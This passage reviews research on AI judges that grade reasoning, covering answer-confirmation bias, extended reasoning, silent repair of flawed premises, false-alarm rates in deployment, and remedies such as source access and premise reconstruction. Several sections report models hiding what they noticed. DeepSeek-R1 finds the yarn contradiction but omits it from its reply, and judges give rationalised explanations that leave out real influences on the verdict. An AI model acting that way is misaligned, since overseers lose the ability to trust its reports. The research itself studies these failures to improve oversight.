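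The researchers gave seven judges 82 solutions that each contained an error and reached a wrong answer. They also gave the judges a reference answer that they said was known to be correct, but which was either the correct answer or the solution's own wrong answer. Endorsing the wrong answer lowered the share of solutions that the judges flagged by 66 percentage points compared with giving the correct answer, and by 39 points compared with giving no reference answer.

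In 177 cases, a judge without a reference answer had correctly identified the first false step. The judges passed two of these when they saw the true answer and 98 (55%) when they saw the false endorsement. They could find these errors, so lack of ability doesn't explain why they passed them. The effect also appeared in closed models, which Sun and colleagues couldn't patch. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions when it had no reference answer and 19% when it saw the false endorsement.

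In the reverse deception, the researchers presented a wrong answer as correct, and the share of sound solutions that judges flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 165 of the 199 new flags, the judge blamed a step within the reasoning, even though, according to the reference labels, these solutions contain no errors. A detailed criticism that names a step can therefore be a rationalisation too.

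Relying on a certified answer can be rational, since an apparent error in the derivation of a result known to be true may be a misreading. However, the prompt warned the judges that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, and they passed errors that they could find. Sun and colleagues' judges had to work out the answer themselves, so they may have relied on it less.

Yeadon and colleagues have much less evidence about errors in solutions that have the right answer. They had only 24 such solutions, and the error undermined the argument for the answer in just two of them. Eight judges' average detection rate on the 24 was 8 points lower when they were given the true answer, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −20 to +3 points, so there may have been no effect.

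### Explanations that follow the verdict

If a judge decides before it checks, its written checks may only justify the decision. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, found signs of this in Qwen3-8B and other open-weight models. They had the judge check each flawed solution 16 times and kept the solutions for which it sometimes caught the wrong step and sometimes passed everything. They then compared its activations between these two kinds of runs, at the blank line just before it wrote about the wrong step. Adding the average difference to its activations during later checks made the judge stricter, and a similar adjustment made it more lenient. So something that affects the verdict is present before the judge writes its check.

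The written check can still be useful. In one example, a solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The unadjusted judge accepted the step without recalculating it. The stricter version did the arithmetic, got x + 59, and so found the error. The adjustment therefore changed the written check as well as the verdict. However, Zhou and colleagues found that making the judge stricter on every solution also made it reject more sound ones.

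*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether irrelevant labels affect judges' explanations. Five small open-weight models compared two summaries of the same document. In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so neither was really better. The researchers labelled one as a language model's work and the other as older software's, then swapped the labels. When later shown the true labels, judges using the ordinary prompt changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time.

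The judges' explanations also changed when the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues report an average difference of about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical. These numbers are hard to interpret because texts with nothing in common would score about 0.5 by the paper's formula, and two comments on the same summaries should score lower. The study therefore suggests that the explanations are unstable but doesn't show how unstable. The judges were also small models, and they compared summaries, which is quite different from checking an argument.

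Judges' explanations can also leave out an influence on the verdict altogether. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled one response as new (2025) and the other as old (1950). On one of its two datasets, the labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points towards the response labelled new. The judges' explanations don't mention such influences, which the study calls "unacknowledged".

Something similar happens when models solve problems. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe of the models' activations was very good at telling correct attempts from incorrect ones, although the models expressed almost as much confidence in their incorrect attempts (4.55 out of 5) as in their correct ones (4.87). The activations therefore contained a sign of the error that the text didn't reveal. But replacing the activations in incorrect attempts with those from correct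 ones produced incoherent text and no right answers.

### Whether training on final answers causes the bias

Sun and colleagues suggest that answer confirmation bias comes from training. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, which encourages the models to produce and confirm answers but not to check the reasons for them. This explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge that they didn't test it. A direct test would compare the same model before and after such training, or reward one copy for correct final answers and another for correct steps.

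There is some evidence that this kind of training isn't the whole explanation. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked models to judge short logical arguments such as this one:

> No dogs are cats.
> No canines are cats.
> So some dogs are canines.

A judge may pass an argument whose conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without written reasoning, it rejected 98% of invalid arguments with false conclusions, but only 67.5% of those with true conclusions. It also accepted every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61% of valid arguments with false conclusions.

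A model may pass a flawed argument because it represents validity and truth in fairly similar ways. Bertolazzi and colleagues found the direction in which a model's activations differ between arguments it calls valid and invalid, and the direction in which they differ between statements it calls true and false. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the truth direction to the activations could make the model call an invalid argument valid.

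Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary chat model that wasn't trained to reason at length, showed a larger bias than Qwen3-14B, which was. The developers of Qwen2.5-32B may still have rewarded right answers at some stage, and accepting an argument because its conclusion is true differs somewhat from trusting a solution because its answer is right. But people make both mistakes without any such training, as when the physics teaching assistants credited a student with reasoning "in his mind". Rewarding final answers may strengthen a tendency that models already have, and we can't tell from Sun and colleagues' experiments how much of the bias comes from those rewards.

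## Whether longer reasoning improves the verdict

Users can often pay for a judge to reason for longer before it gives a verdict. The judge could use the extra text to check steps it would otherwise skim, or to make excuses for a bad step, as DeepSeek-R1 did for the subtraction missing from Henry's solution.

### Three ways to compare judges

The cleanest test runs the same model on the same items with extended reasoning on and then off, which several of Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow. If nothing else changes, any difference beyond chance must come from the reasoning. With reasoning off, however, some judges still write a page of analysis in their reply, while others have to answer with only a number. Extended reasoning will tend to look more useful when compared with the number-only answers.

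Other studies keep reasoning on and vary the effort setting, which isolates the effect of longer reasoning. They can't show how a judge would perform without reasoning. A judge that gains nothing from the highest setting may still depend on the reasoning it does at the default setting.

Comparing reasoning models with other models doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because the models also differ in size, age and training. The results of such comparisons also conflict. When Pandit and colleagues had judges mark every step of olympiad solutions as right or wrong, the reasoning model o4-mini scored 68.1 out of 100 and GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 24.7. Among the logic tutors, however, GPT-4.1 did slightly better than o3 and much better than DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models. Some developers release two versions of a model, only one of which reasons at length.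 Comparing those versions is better, but their training differs too.

### Picking the better of two answers

Many of the tests with a switch ask the judge which of two responses is better. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, did this with three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with a known right choice. The largest of the three, with 4 billion parameters, chose correctly this often:

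| Type of pair | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning (maths and code) | 77.1% | 96.1% |

Reasoning raised the smallest model's score on maths and code by 19 points, but the model stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety with or without it. This suggests that a judge needs some basic ability before reasoning helps it much. On safety, the largest model did better with a detailed rubric (95.3% correct) than with reasoning switched on. Reasoning also made that model harder to sway with padding. When the researchers lengthened the worse response, the model's verdicts were consistent 83.5% of the time with reasoning and 73.9% without.

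*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three collections. Again the big gains were in maths and code. On safety and factual knowledge, reasoning helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In some of the cases the researchers read, the judge reached a worse verdict because its reasoning brought in irrelevant considerations.

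Larger models seem to gain less from reasoning. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges of text and images, found that reasoning clearly improved models with 8 billion parameters. It found little benefit in larger models and some signs of stronger bias.

The large gains in maths don't show that reasoning helps a judge find flaws. Extended reasoning makes models better at solving problems, so it would help a judge pick the solution with the right answer even if the judge never read the working. In the test by Sun and colleagues, a judge can't succeed this way.

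### Errors in proofs

Proofs are a better test because they often have no final answer to match. Longer reasoning clearly helped in Pandit and colleagues' test, where raising the effort setting raised the score of gpt-oss-20B from 59.7 to 70.9 and that of gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6. This is the same kind of score as in *ProcessBench*, so a judge can't improve it just by rejecting more steps. The published averages imply that gpt-oss-120B at the higher setting accepted about 94% of the sound steps but caught only about 62% of the wrong ones.

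*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* gave judges a reference solution and compared their verdicts with human pass-or-fail decisions. With more reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120B's agreement with the human graders rose from 72% to 84%. The 72% is poor, since a judge that marked every proof in the full collection as a fail would agree with the graders 66% of the time.

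Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the graders on 84% of proofs at both its default and high reasoning settings, though the high setting cost four times as much. The sample had only 200 proofs, so the comparison could have missed a difference of a few points. The model also reasons at its default setting, and the result suggests that this was already enough for the task, particularly with a correct solution to compare against.

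Naik and colleagues tested open-weight models on 400 proofs. High reasoning effort made the models more accurate and more likely to give the same verdict when asked again. But combining verdicts from several differently worded prompts, without high effort, mostly did better than using high effort with a single prompt, except for gpt-oss-120B, which was more accurate with high effort. Some of the benefit of longer reasoning may therefore come simply from spending more computation on each proof, which a developer can also do in other ways.

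Sun and colleagues' results are less encouraging. All nine of their main judges ran at high effort and still passed many of the flawed solutions. The judges also used more tokens to grade these solutions than to solve the problems, whereas the human participants spent less time grading than solving. Sun and colleagues take the extra tokens as a sign that the models found grading difficult. A simpler explanation is that many judges solved the problem first and then read the solution, which takes more tokens even if the reading is easy.

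These judges reasoned at length and still failed, but this doesn't show that the longer reasoning caused the failures. Sun and colleagues didn't run the same judges at a lower reasoning setting, where the judges might have done even worse.

### Ratings of informal arguments

In their 2025 experiments, Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of judges with and without extended reasoning. For each pair of critiques of the same position, they counted an error if the judge ranked the critiques in the opposite order to Cooper, with a larger error when Cooper's ratings were further apart. Lower scores are better, and random ratings scored 0.173.

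In six of the pairs, both judges were the same model with a different setting:

| Judge | Error without extended reasoning | Error with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |

The average change across these six pairs is zero. Each score has a margin of error of about ±0.02, which is larger than any of the differences. Both judges in a pair rated the same critiques, so the margin of error on the differences is probably somewhat smaller. The other four pairs were sibling models, and their results were just as mixed.

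Cooper and colleagues found this surprising, because they believe longer reasoning can improve ratings. Their best guess is that developers train models to reason at length mostly on maths and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy. The larger gains on maths and code in the preference tests fit that explanation. The 19-point gain on hard chat fits less well, though it came from a much smaller model.

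*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) later found a benefit, using the same kind of ranking error to compare ratings given with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, the error fell by 8% for Qwen 3.6-27B (from 0.1082 to 0.0997) and by 23% for Claude Opus 4.8 (from 0.0651 to 0.0501).

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they used different baselines. In the 2025 experiments, the judges without extended reasoning still wrote out an analysis before giving their ratings. In the 2026 test, Qwen had to give a single digit straight away, and the researchers averaged the digits from 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. They couldn't get those probabilities for Opus 4.8, so they turned off its extended thinking, asked for a number from 0 to 99 and averaged eight replies. The ratings with reasoning were averages of three attempts.

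Some written analysis may help a judge of informal arguments, and extended reasoning may add little more. Opus 4.8 may also make better use of reasoning than the models of 2025 did. These explanations could be distinguished by testing Opus 4.8 when it gives only a number, when it writes an analysis and when it uses extended reasoning. The 2026 test was also small and has no reported margins of error, so the 8% reduction for Qwen could be noise.

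The Conceptual Reasoning Index can't show whether longer reasoning improves verdicts, because Cooper and colleagues ran every model only at its maximum effort for the August 2026 results. Scores have risen since late 2024, as reasoning models spread, but the models also improved in many other ways over the same period.

### Reasoning that never reaches a verdict

In *ArgBench*, Ajjour and colleagues compared telling models to think step by step with asking only for the answer. Nine of the 11 models scored higher at rating and ranking arguments when they thought step by step. But on a second group of tasks, which includes naming fallacies, several of the stronger models did much worse with step-by-step thinking. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 0.556 to 0.465 out of 1.

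In one task from that second group, the model sees a claim and two candidates for its unstated premise, and has to choose the one that fits. Thinking step by step lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 0.865 to 0.549 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.850 to 0.673, but raised Mistral 22B's from 0.652 to 0.753. The task tests whether a model can recognise a suitable premise, which is easier than noticing that an argument lacks one.

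Another problem with Qwen3-32B's scores is that it used up its token allowance before answering 76% of the rating and ranking items and 78% of the items in the second group. Ajjour and colleagues assigned random labels to those items. In one example, a student tells a professor that they deserve an A because they studied during their grandmother's funeral and turned down a heart transplant. Qwen3-32B considered the right answer, "appeal to emotion", early on, but then went through other fallacies one by one and ran out of tokens while considering an irrelevant one.

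The random labels explain much of the drop on the premise task. Qwen3-32B's average score for rating and ranking rose from 0.394 to 0.430, even though about three quarters of its labels were random. When it had to say whether a claim could be improved, it scored 0.270 with a plain request and 0.484 with step-by-step thinking. Random guessing between two equally common labels scores about 0.5 on this measure, while a model that nearly always gives the same label scores much less. The improvement may therefore show only that random labels score higher than strongly biased ones.

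Ajjour and colleagues didn't adjust the token limit for each model, and a higher limit might have let Qwen3-32B finish. But there is always some limit in everyday use, and a judge that reaches it before finishing gives no verdict. Counting these missing verdicts as passes or fails makes detection rates misleading.

### Contradictions that the reply leaves out

Extended reasoning can also help a model find a flaw that it then doesn't report. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 1,200 maths problems with planted errors. Some problems contained two contradictory statements. Others included a partial solution with a wrong step, which the model had to continue. The models were solving problems, not grading them, but the study is useful here because it tested three Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, both with and without an instruction to check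 the premises for errors.

| Share of flaws reported | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-235B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No instruction, reasoning off | 20.6% | 24.8% | 24.7% |
| No instruction, reasoning on | 26.8% | 32.4% | 35.3% |
| Told to check, reasoning off | 59.9% | 61.8% | 70.0% |
| Told to check, reasoning on | 57.2% | 60.5% | 70.1% |

Reasoning raised the share of flaws that the models reported by 6 to 11 percentage points without the instruction, but made almost no difference with it. The instruction also added far fewer tokens than reasoning did. On the easiest problems, Qwen3-235B wrote an average of 347 tokens with neither, 522 with the instruction alone and 3,629 with reasoning alone.

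The instruction may help less than it appears to. A model told to look for errors may report some that aren't there, and Li and colleagues didn't measure how often models objected to problems that were sound.

Comparing different models would have given a different impression of whether reasoning helps. Without an instruction to check, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reported 19.6% of the flaws, while the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 reported 40.5%. The reasoning model o4-mini reported only 4.0% without the instruction, but 74.2% with it.

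Part of the explanation may be that reasoning models notice flaws and keep quiet about them. One problem gives these facts:

> Mariah used 1/4 of a skein of yarn, and her grandma used 1/2.
> A skein has 364 yards.
> Mariah used 182 yards.

A quarter of 364 is 91, so the facts about Mariah contradict each other. DeepSeek-R1 rechecked the numbers several times in its reasoning and wrote, "So that contradicts." It then guessed that the fraction was a distraction, used the 182 yards, and answered that the two had used 364 yards altogether, without mentioning the contradiction in its reply. This was a silent repair of the question, and the reasoning shows that the model had noticed the contradiction.

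Li and colleagues suspect that o3-mini and o4-mini also often leave out flaws they have noticed, which would explain why the models report so few unless told to check. Li and colleagues give examples but no count, so it isn't clear how often this happens. Another possible explanation is that the models don't look for contradictions until asked. The newer models that went ahead with an impossible engineering problem nearly always mentioned the defect, so models don't inevitably leave out a flaw they know about.

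### Checking the argument or reconstructing it

There are two plausible accounts of what a judge does with longer reasoning. On one, it uses the extra text to check whether each step follows from the material before it. On the other, it works out its own version of the argument and uses that to justify a verdict. The accounts make different predictions about what happens to each kind of flaw as reasoning gets longer:

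| Flaw | If the judge mainly checks | If the judge mainly reconstructs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing premise | It reports more claims that have no source | It supplies the premises it can guess and reports only those it can't |
| Missing step | It reports more lines that don't follow from the previous ones | It derives the missing line itself and passes more solutions |
| Contradiction | It reports more conflicts | It picks one side of a conflict and may not mention the other |

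Missing steps should give the clearest test of reconstruction, because a capable model can nearly always derive the missing line. In Sun and colleagues' study, all nine judges did poorly on missing steps at high effort, and DeepSeek-R1 filled in Henry's subtraction. This looks like reconstruction, but the human participants also did poorly, so unclear instructions could also be responsible. The data are public, so anyone could run a model such as Qwen3-4B on the 228 missing-step items with its reasoning on and off. If it caught fewer with reasoning on, that would be good evidence for reconstruction.

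Judges in Pandit and colleagues' test improved with more reasoning effort, which favours the explanation based on checking. However, the scores don't separate unjustified steps from false statements, so the judges may have improved only at detecting false statements.

The best evidence on missing premises also favours checking. In Rovai and Rovai's study of grading categories for eye disease, deliberation reduced silent repair in two models. The missing-premise items in Sun and colleagues' test are less informative, because a judge that tried to solve the altered question would often find the flaw too.

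The evidence on contradictions fits both accounts. The Qwen3 models reported more flaws with reasoning on, which looks like checking, while DeepSeek-R1 found the contradiction about the yarn but worked around it. Perhaps longer reasoning makes a model more likely to find a contradiction, and the model then reports it if instructed to check, or picks a number and continues if its task is to find the answer. That would explain why reasoning stopped helping the Qwen3 models once they were instructed to check.

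If this is right, a judge that solves the problem before grading is much like DeepSeek-R1, because it is biased toward overlooking problems in the reasoning that leads to the answer. The probe's estimates for GPT-oss-20B rose, but this is only weak support, since they would also have risen if the probe merely predicted the verdict.

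## Using judges in practice, and changes that improve detection

In most tests of judges, a large share of the items are flawed. But when a company runs a judge on its own product, most of what the judge evaluates is sound, and someone has to look into every flag.

### Two judges at work

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines the judge built into an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. It compares the company's automatic quality check with a human review of the same simulated conversations. In one batch, the check caught two of the nine recurring problems that the review confirmed. In another, it passed all 100 conversations, although the review confirmed 23 defects in them.

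The judge did best on problems visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. It did worst on problems that can only be found by comparing several turns. In one conversation, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. Whether the agent should do so depends on what is already in the cart, which the last message doesn't show.

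The judge detected more than these results suggest. In 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about the cart or order confirmation. It could score only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. None of the notes changed the outcome, because the company's check fails a conversation only for a crash or for breaking certain fixed rules. The low catch rate therefore reflects how the company used the judge's output more than what the judge could detect.

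Most of these defects are failures to keep track of an order rather than flaws in an argument. The allergy case does resemble local incoherence, since a reply that reads well can conflict with something the customer said earlier. But the simulated conversations included unusually many such cases, so the check might catch a larger share of problems in ordinary orders.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite problem at MagicSchool, an education company. The company runs 21 judges, each looking for one kind of failure in its AI tools' responses. On 2,482 invented test cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 (0.6%) were correct. After the team changed them, the judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 (49%) were correct.

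The team chose a model for each judge separately and rewrote many of the rubrics so that only clear failures count. Most judges now also run several times on each response and flag it to the analysts only if it fails every run. To check that the judges could still detect serious failures, the team tested them on 570 blatant ones, and the judges caught all of them.

Two of the 21 judges assess reasoning, one looking for weak or unsupported arguments and the other for shallow reasoning. Their combined flags fell from about 1,737 to about four. Their new rubrics require the failure to dominate the response, so a response with a single missing premise should now pass. At least 30 of the 43 correct flags were for malformed or cut-off text. The study is therefore good evidence about reducing false alarms, but it provides little evidence about detecting flawed reasoning.

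The improvement is also less certain than it looks, because the team relied partly on fixed rules to dismiss the earlier flags but checked all the later ones by hand. It also adjusted the judges using the same 2,482 cases on which it then reported results.

### When flaws are rare

MagicSchool's experience follows from simple arithmetic. If p is the share of items that are flawed, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate, then

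share of flags that are correct = p·d ÷ (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

In *C2-Faith*, o4-mini flagged 94.2% of the solutions with an altered step and 40.4% of the sound ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 solutions are flawed. At these rates, the judge would flag about 94 of the flawed solutions and 364 of the sound ones, so only about one in five of its flags would be correct.

The table compares this judge with two others. One is GPT-5 judging the olympiad solutions in *Hard2Verify*. The other is a system by Fox and colleagues that lists the facts a clinical note should contain, checks for each one and flags the note if a critical fact is missing.

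| Judge | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Flags correct if 50% are flawed | If 10% are flawed | If 1% are flawed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini, altered steps | 94.2% | 40.4% | 70% | 21% | 2% |
| GPT-5, olympiad solutions | 93.7% | 14.3% | 87% | 42% | 6% |
| Fact-by-fact check, clinical notes | 24.6% | 2.7% | 90% | 50% | 8% |

The fact-by-fact check misses three quarters of the flawed notes and has by far the lowest net discrimination of the three, but its flags are the most likely to be correct. When flaws are rare, the false-positive rate matters much more than the detection rate. No judge in the table would be much use for finding a flaw that occurs in one item in a hundred, unless a wrong flag causes almost no trouble.

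A pass can still be informative. In the example, only about six of the 542 solutions that o4-mini passes are flawed, so a pass lowers the chance that a solution is flawed from 10% to about 1%.

### Training on expert ratings

A developer can also train a judge on experts' ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* did this with Qwen 3.6-27B, which had given top ratings to 29% of the worthless model-written critiques of philosophical arguments in one test set. After training, the model no longer gave such critiques top ratings.

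Experts only have to rate each critique, without writing out their reasoning, which would take them far longer. Qwen rates each critique with a single digit, and training moves its probabilities towards the expert's rating and the digits next to it. Across five ways of dividing the data, training closed about half the gap between Qwen and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The judge was still improving when training stopped. In one follow-up with only 262 training critiques, its ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.053 after twelve passes through the data.

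Training could have taught Qwen to mark down writing that sounds like a model's. The improvement remained when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so Qwen hadn't just memorised particular wording, though it may still rely on cues that rewording doesn't remove.

These results concern the overall quality of critiques, so they don't show whether the trained judge detects more missing premises. Training might even make it rate reports of missing premises lower, because the experts' rubric gives low ratings to most critiques that only say a claim is unjustified. A developer who wants a judge to report missing premises would need ratings that reward such reports.

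### Showing the judge the source

A judge can't detect that a summary contradicts an article it hasn't seen. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked an assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that the passages it had found didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

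On a set of human-labeled claims, giving three judges the source raised their net discrimination from 13–17 points to 55–59 points. Access to the source made a much larger difference than the choice among these judges, even though the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge reached 98% of the detection rate it had with the whole source.

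Giving judges a reference answer can make their complaints less reliable. Seeing the article improved the precision of judges of news summaries (the share of their complaints that were correct), but adding a correct summary removed 82% of that improvement. An article can be summarised well in many ways, and the judges probably treated some differences from the reference as errors. The logic tutors made a similar mistake when they rejected valid steps that differed from the expert's. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

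Giving the judge a source could have a drawback when it evaluates arguments. In the bridge example, the inspection report lets the judge check whether the missing premise is true, which helps a user who wants to know whether the bridge is safe. But the report may also make silent repair more likely, because the judge has to keep the inspectors' findings separate from what the author wrote. Asking for separate verdicts on whether the conclusion is true and whether the stated reasons support it might reduce this risk. Kumar and colleagues tested for errors against a source, so their results don't show whether a source has this drawback for arguments.

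### Writing out unstated premises

A more direct remedy for silent repair is to make the repair visible. Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, built a system that does this for criticisms in peer reviews, some of which depend on false claims about the paper. It works like this:

1. A model rewrites the criticism as a conclusion and a list of premises, including the unstated ones.
2. The model translates these into formal logic, and a program checks whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, or if the argument is circular, the model tries again.
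3. A model checks whether the rewritten argument is faithful to the original, and otherwise sends it back.
4. A judge rates the accuracy of each premise from 1 to 5. The criticism fails if any premise gets a 1 or 2.

Graduate students rated the same criticisms, both as a whole and premise by premise. When GPT-5 rated whole criticisms, its agreement with the students on which ones were faulty was 0.218 out of 1, and this rose to 0.481 when it rated the premises separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved more, from 0.137 to 0.466.

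Part of the gain may come from the human labels, because the students' verdicts changed along with the method. When a criticism mixes true and false premises, a student rating the whole criticism has to weigh them together, and Ryu and colleagues found that such ratings often diverged. Students may find it easier to agree on separate premises. This is also a reason to use the method, since a judge can't match a standard that people apply inconsistently.

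The logic program can only confirm that a conclusion follows once the model has added premises. As Govier pointed out, adding a premise can make any argument valid, so the test is whether the added premises are plausible. The system's advantage is that it writes these premises out, so a judge can assess them and a reader can see that the author didn't state them.

It also matters whether models add the right premises. The students rated the reconstructions 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness on average, but models mostly failed when they had to produce them without the two checks. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested a related skill in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, using arguments from three encyclopedia articles on moral theories. They gave 12 models a passage from the article and either the premises or the conclusion, and asked for the rest. The models scored between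 0.39 and 0.51 out of 1.

The models often listed too many claims. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find raised its score on those questions from 0.510 to 0.662. Someone judging a new argument doesn't know this number, and a judge that lists every conceivable assumption will report gaps in sound arguments. The scores are rough because the language model that graded the answers agreed only moderately with a human grader (0.52 after correction for chance). The task was also easier than finding an unstated premise, because the passage usually contained the premises.

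### One rubric or many separate checks

Checking premises separately may help, but *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that it is better not to split up the grading rubric. The tests included 235 argumentative essays by school pupils, which experts had marked from 1 to 6. Five models marked the essays, first with a single rubric and then with a version that a model had split into weighted criteria and subcriteria.

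The split rubric increased the average error of all five models. GPT-4o's error rose from 11.9% to 15.5% of the scale, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed. On biology questions with up to 22 required points, checking one point at a time reduced the errors of the three smaller models but not of the two larger ones. Most of those differences were within the margin of error. None of the models used extended reasoning.

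A Princeton study, *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), seems to support splitting a judge's rules into separate checks. Six judges assessed replies against 57 rules for how an AI assistant should behave, once with all the rules together and once with each rule separately. In one reply, an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule on medical and other regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked all 57 together.

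When a judge applied two rules, its overall verdict conflicted with its separate verdicts on the rules for about 10% to 30% of replies. With all 57 rules, this rose to about 40% to 80%. Nearly all the significant changes in verdicts on individual rules were towards leniency. Making the judge go through the rules one by one within a single response helped three models but made two worse. Training worked better, reducing one model's rate of conflict from 71% to 38%.

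Some of the increase is only arithmetic. A judge that wrongly objected to 2% of replies under each rule, independently, would object to 68% of them under at least one of 57 rules. But the verdicts on individual rules also changed, so arithmetic can't explain the whole increase. The study measures consistency, not accuracy. The verdicts on separate rules may be too strict, and people could reasonably disagree about the melatonin reply.

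The two studies are compatible because the judge had a different task in each. An essay mark sums up many qualities, and adding up marks for separate criteria reproduces an expert's overall impression poorly. Someone checking an argument for a particular flaw needs a result for that flaw alone, without unrelated qualities such as spelling averaged in. For that purpose, Fox and colleagues got much better results from a separate verdict on each fact than from one score for the whole note. When they averaged the verdicts on about 38 facts into a single score, most of the benefit disappeared, because one missing fact barely changes the average.

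Separate checks create more opportunities for false alarms, though. Rohlfs and colleagues simplified the checklists in 11 of their 21 rubrics because any one item could trigger a flag. A sensible compromise may be to use a few separate checks for the most important flaws, such as one for missing premises and one for contradictions, and to measure their combined false-positive rate.

### Formal checkers and several judges

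Programs that check formal logic are the most reliable judges of whether a conclusion follows, but they can only check an argument that has been translated into formal logic. This approach worked well for the logic puzzles in *LogicGraph*. Ordinary arguments are harder to translate, and a model that translates them can fill a gap in the reasoning without marking the addition.

Simpler programs can help check claims that have a source. Kumar and colleagues tested a small model that only decides whether a statement follows from a text. Given the source, it found 92.7% of the marked errors, compared with 91.5% for a language-model judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it did little better than chance on summaries that paraphrased their source.

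A model trained specifically to verify reasoning can still do poorly on harder material. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B did much worse on *Hard2Verify* than on *ProcessBench*.

Requiring several judges to agree can reduce false alarms. If three judges each performed like o4-mini in *C2-Faith* and made their mistakes independently, requiring all three to flag a solution would lower the false-positive rate from 40.4% to 6.6% and the detection rate from 94.2% to 83.6%. If 10% of solutions were flawed, 58% of flags would then be correct, compared with 21% for a single judge.

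In practice, judges don't make mistakes independently, particularly when they are runs of the same model, as at MagicSchool. When Fox and colleagues repeated their clinical test, the judges gave the same verdict on a note 93.2% of the time, so a second run added little. Combining eight runs made the judges slightly better at telling notes with an omission from their clean versions, but never good enough to use. Judges from different companies may differ more in which flaws they miss, although Raina and colleagues' legal judges, which came from three companies, still agreed with one another more than with the law students.

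The rule for combining judges' verdicts also matters. A team with too many false alarms can count a flaw only when every judge flags it. If missing a flaw is worse, a flag from any one judge should be enough, but the false-positive rate will rise.

### Hiding the answer and forbidding repairs

If a right answer makes a judge less critical, removing the answer before the judge reads the solution might help. *C2-Faith* comes close to testing this in one task, where the judge saw a solution only up to the step in question and so never saw the final answer. On this task, o4-mini raised far fewer false alarms than when it read whole solutions, and it detected flaws at about the same rate. But it also had only one step to check, which probably explains most of the drop in false alarms. A cleaner test would give a judge the same full solutions with and without the last line.

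Hiding the answer may not help much with a strong judge, since it can solve most problems itself. Yeadon and colleagues' results suggest at least not telling the judge that an answer is correct unless the task requires it. Their judges passed many errors that they could find without that information.

The other obvious remedy is to tell the judge not to fill gaps, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Sun and colleagues' study, three of the judges were told to reject any solution with a gap and still passed most of those with a missing step. In the eye-disease study, models told to read literally still repaired defective categories. But models solving maths problems reported two to three times as many planted flaws when told to check the premises.

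Fox and colleagues compared three versions of a prompt on clinical notes. The original stated that omissions are not errors, and deleting that line did not improve detection. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised the share of omissions detected from 13.1% to 25.6%, while the false-positive rate stayed at 12.1%. Automatically rewriting the prompt did not reliably improve results. One rewritten prompt gained 5.2 points on the notes used to select it but lost 2.3 points on new ones.

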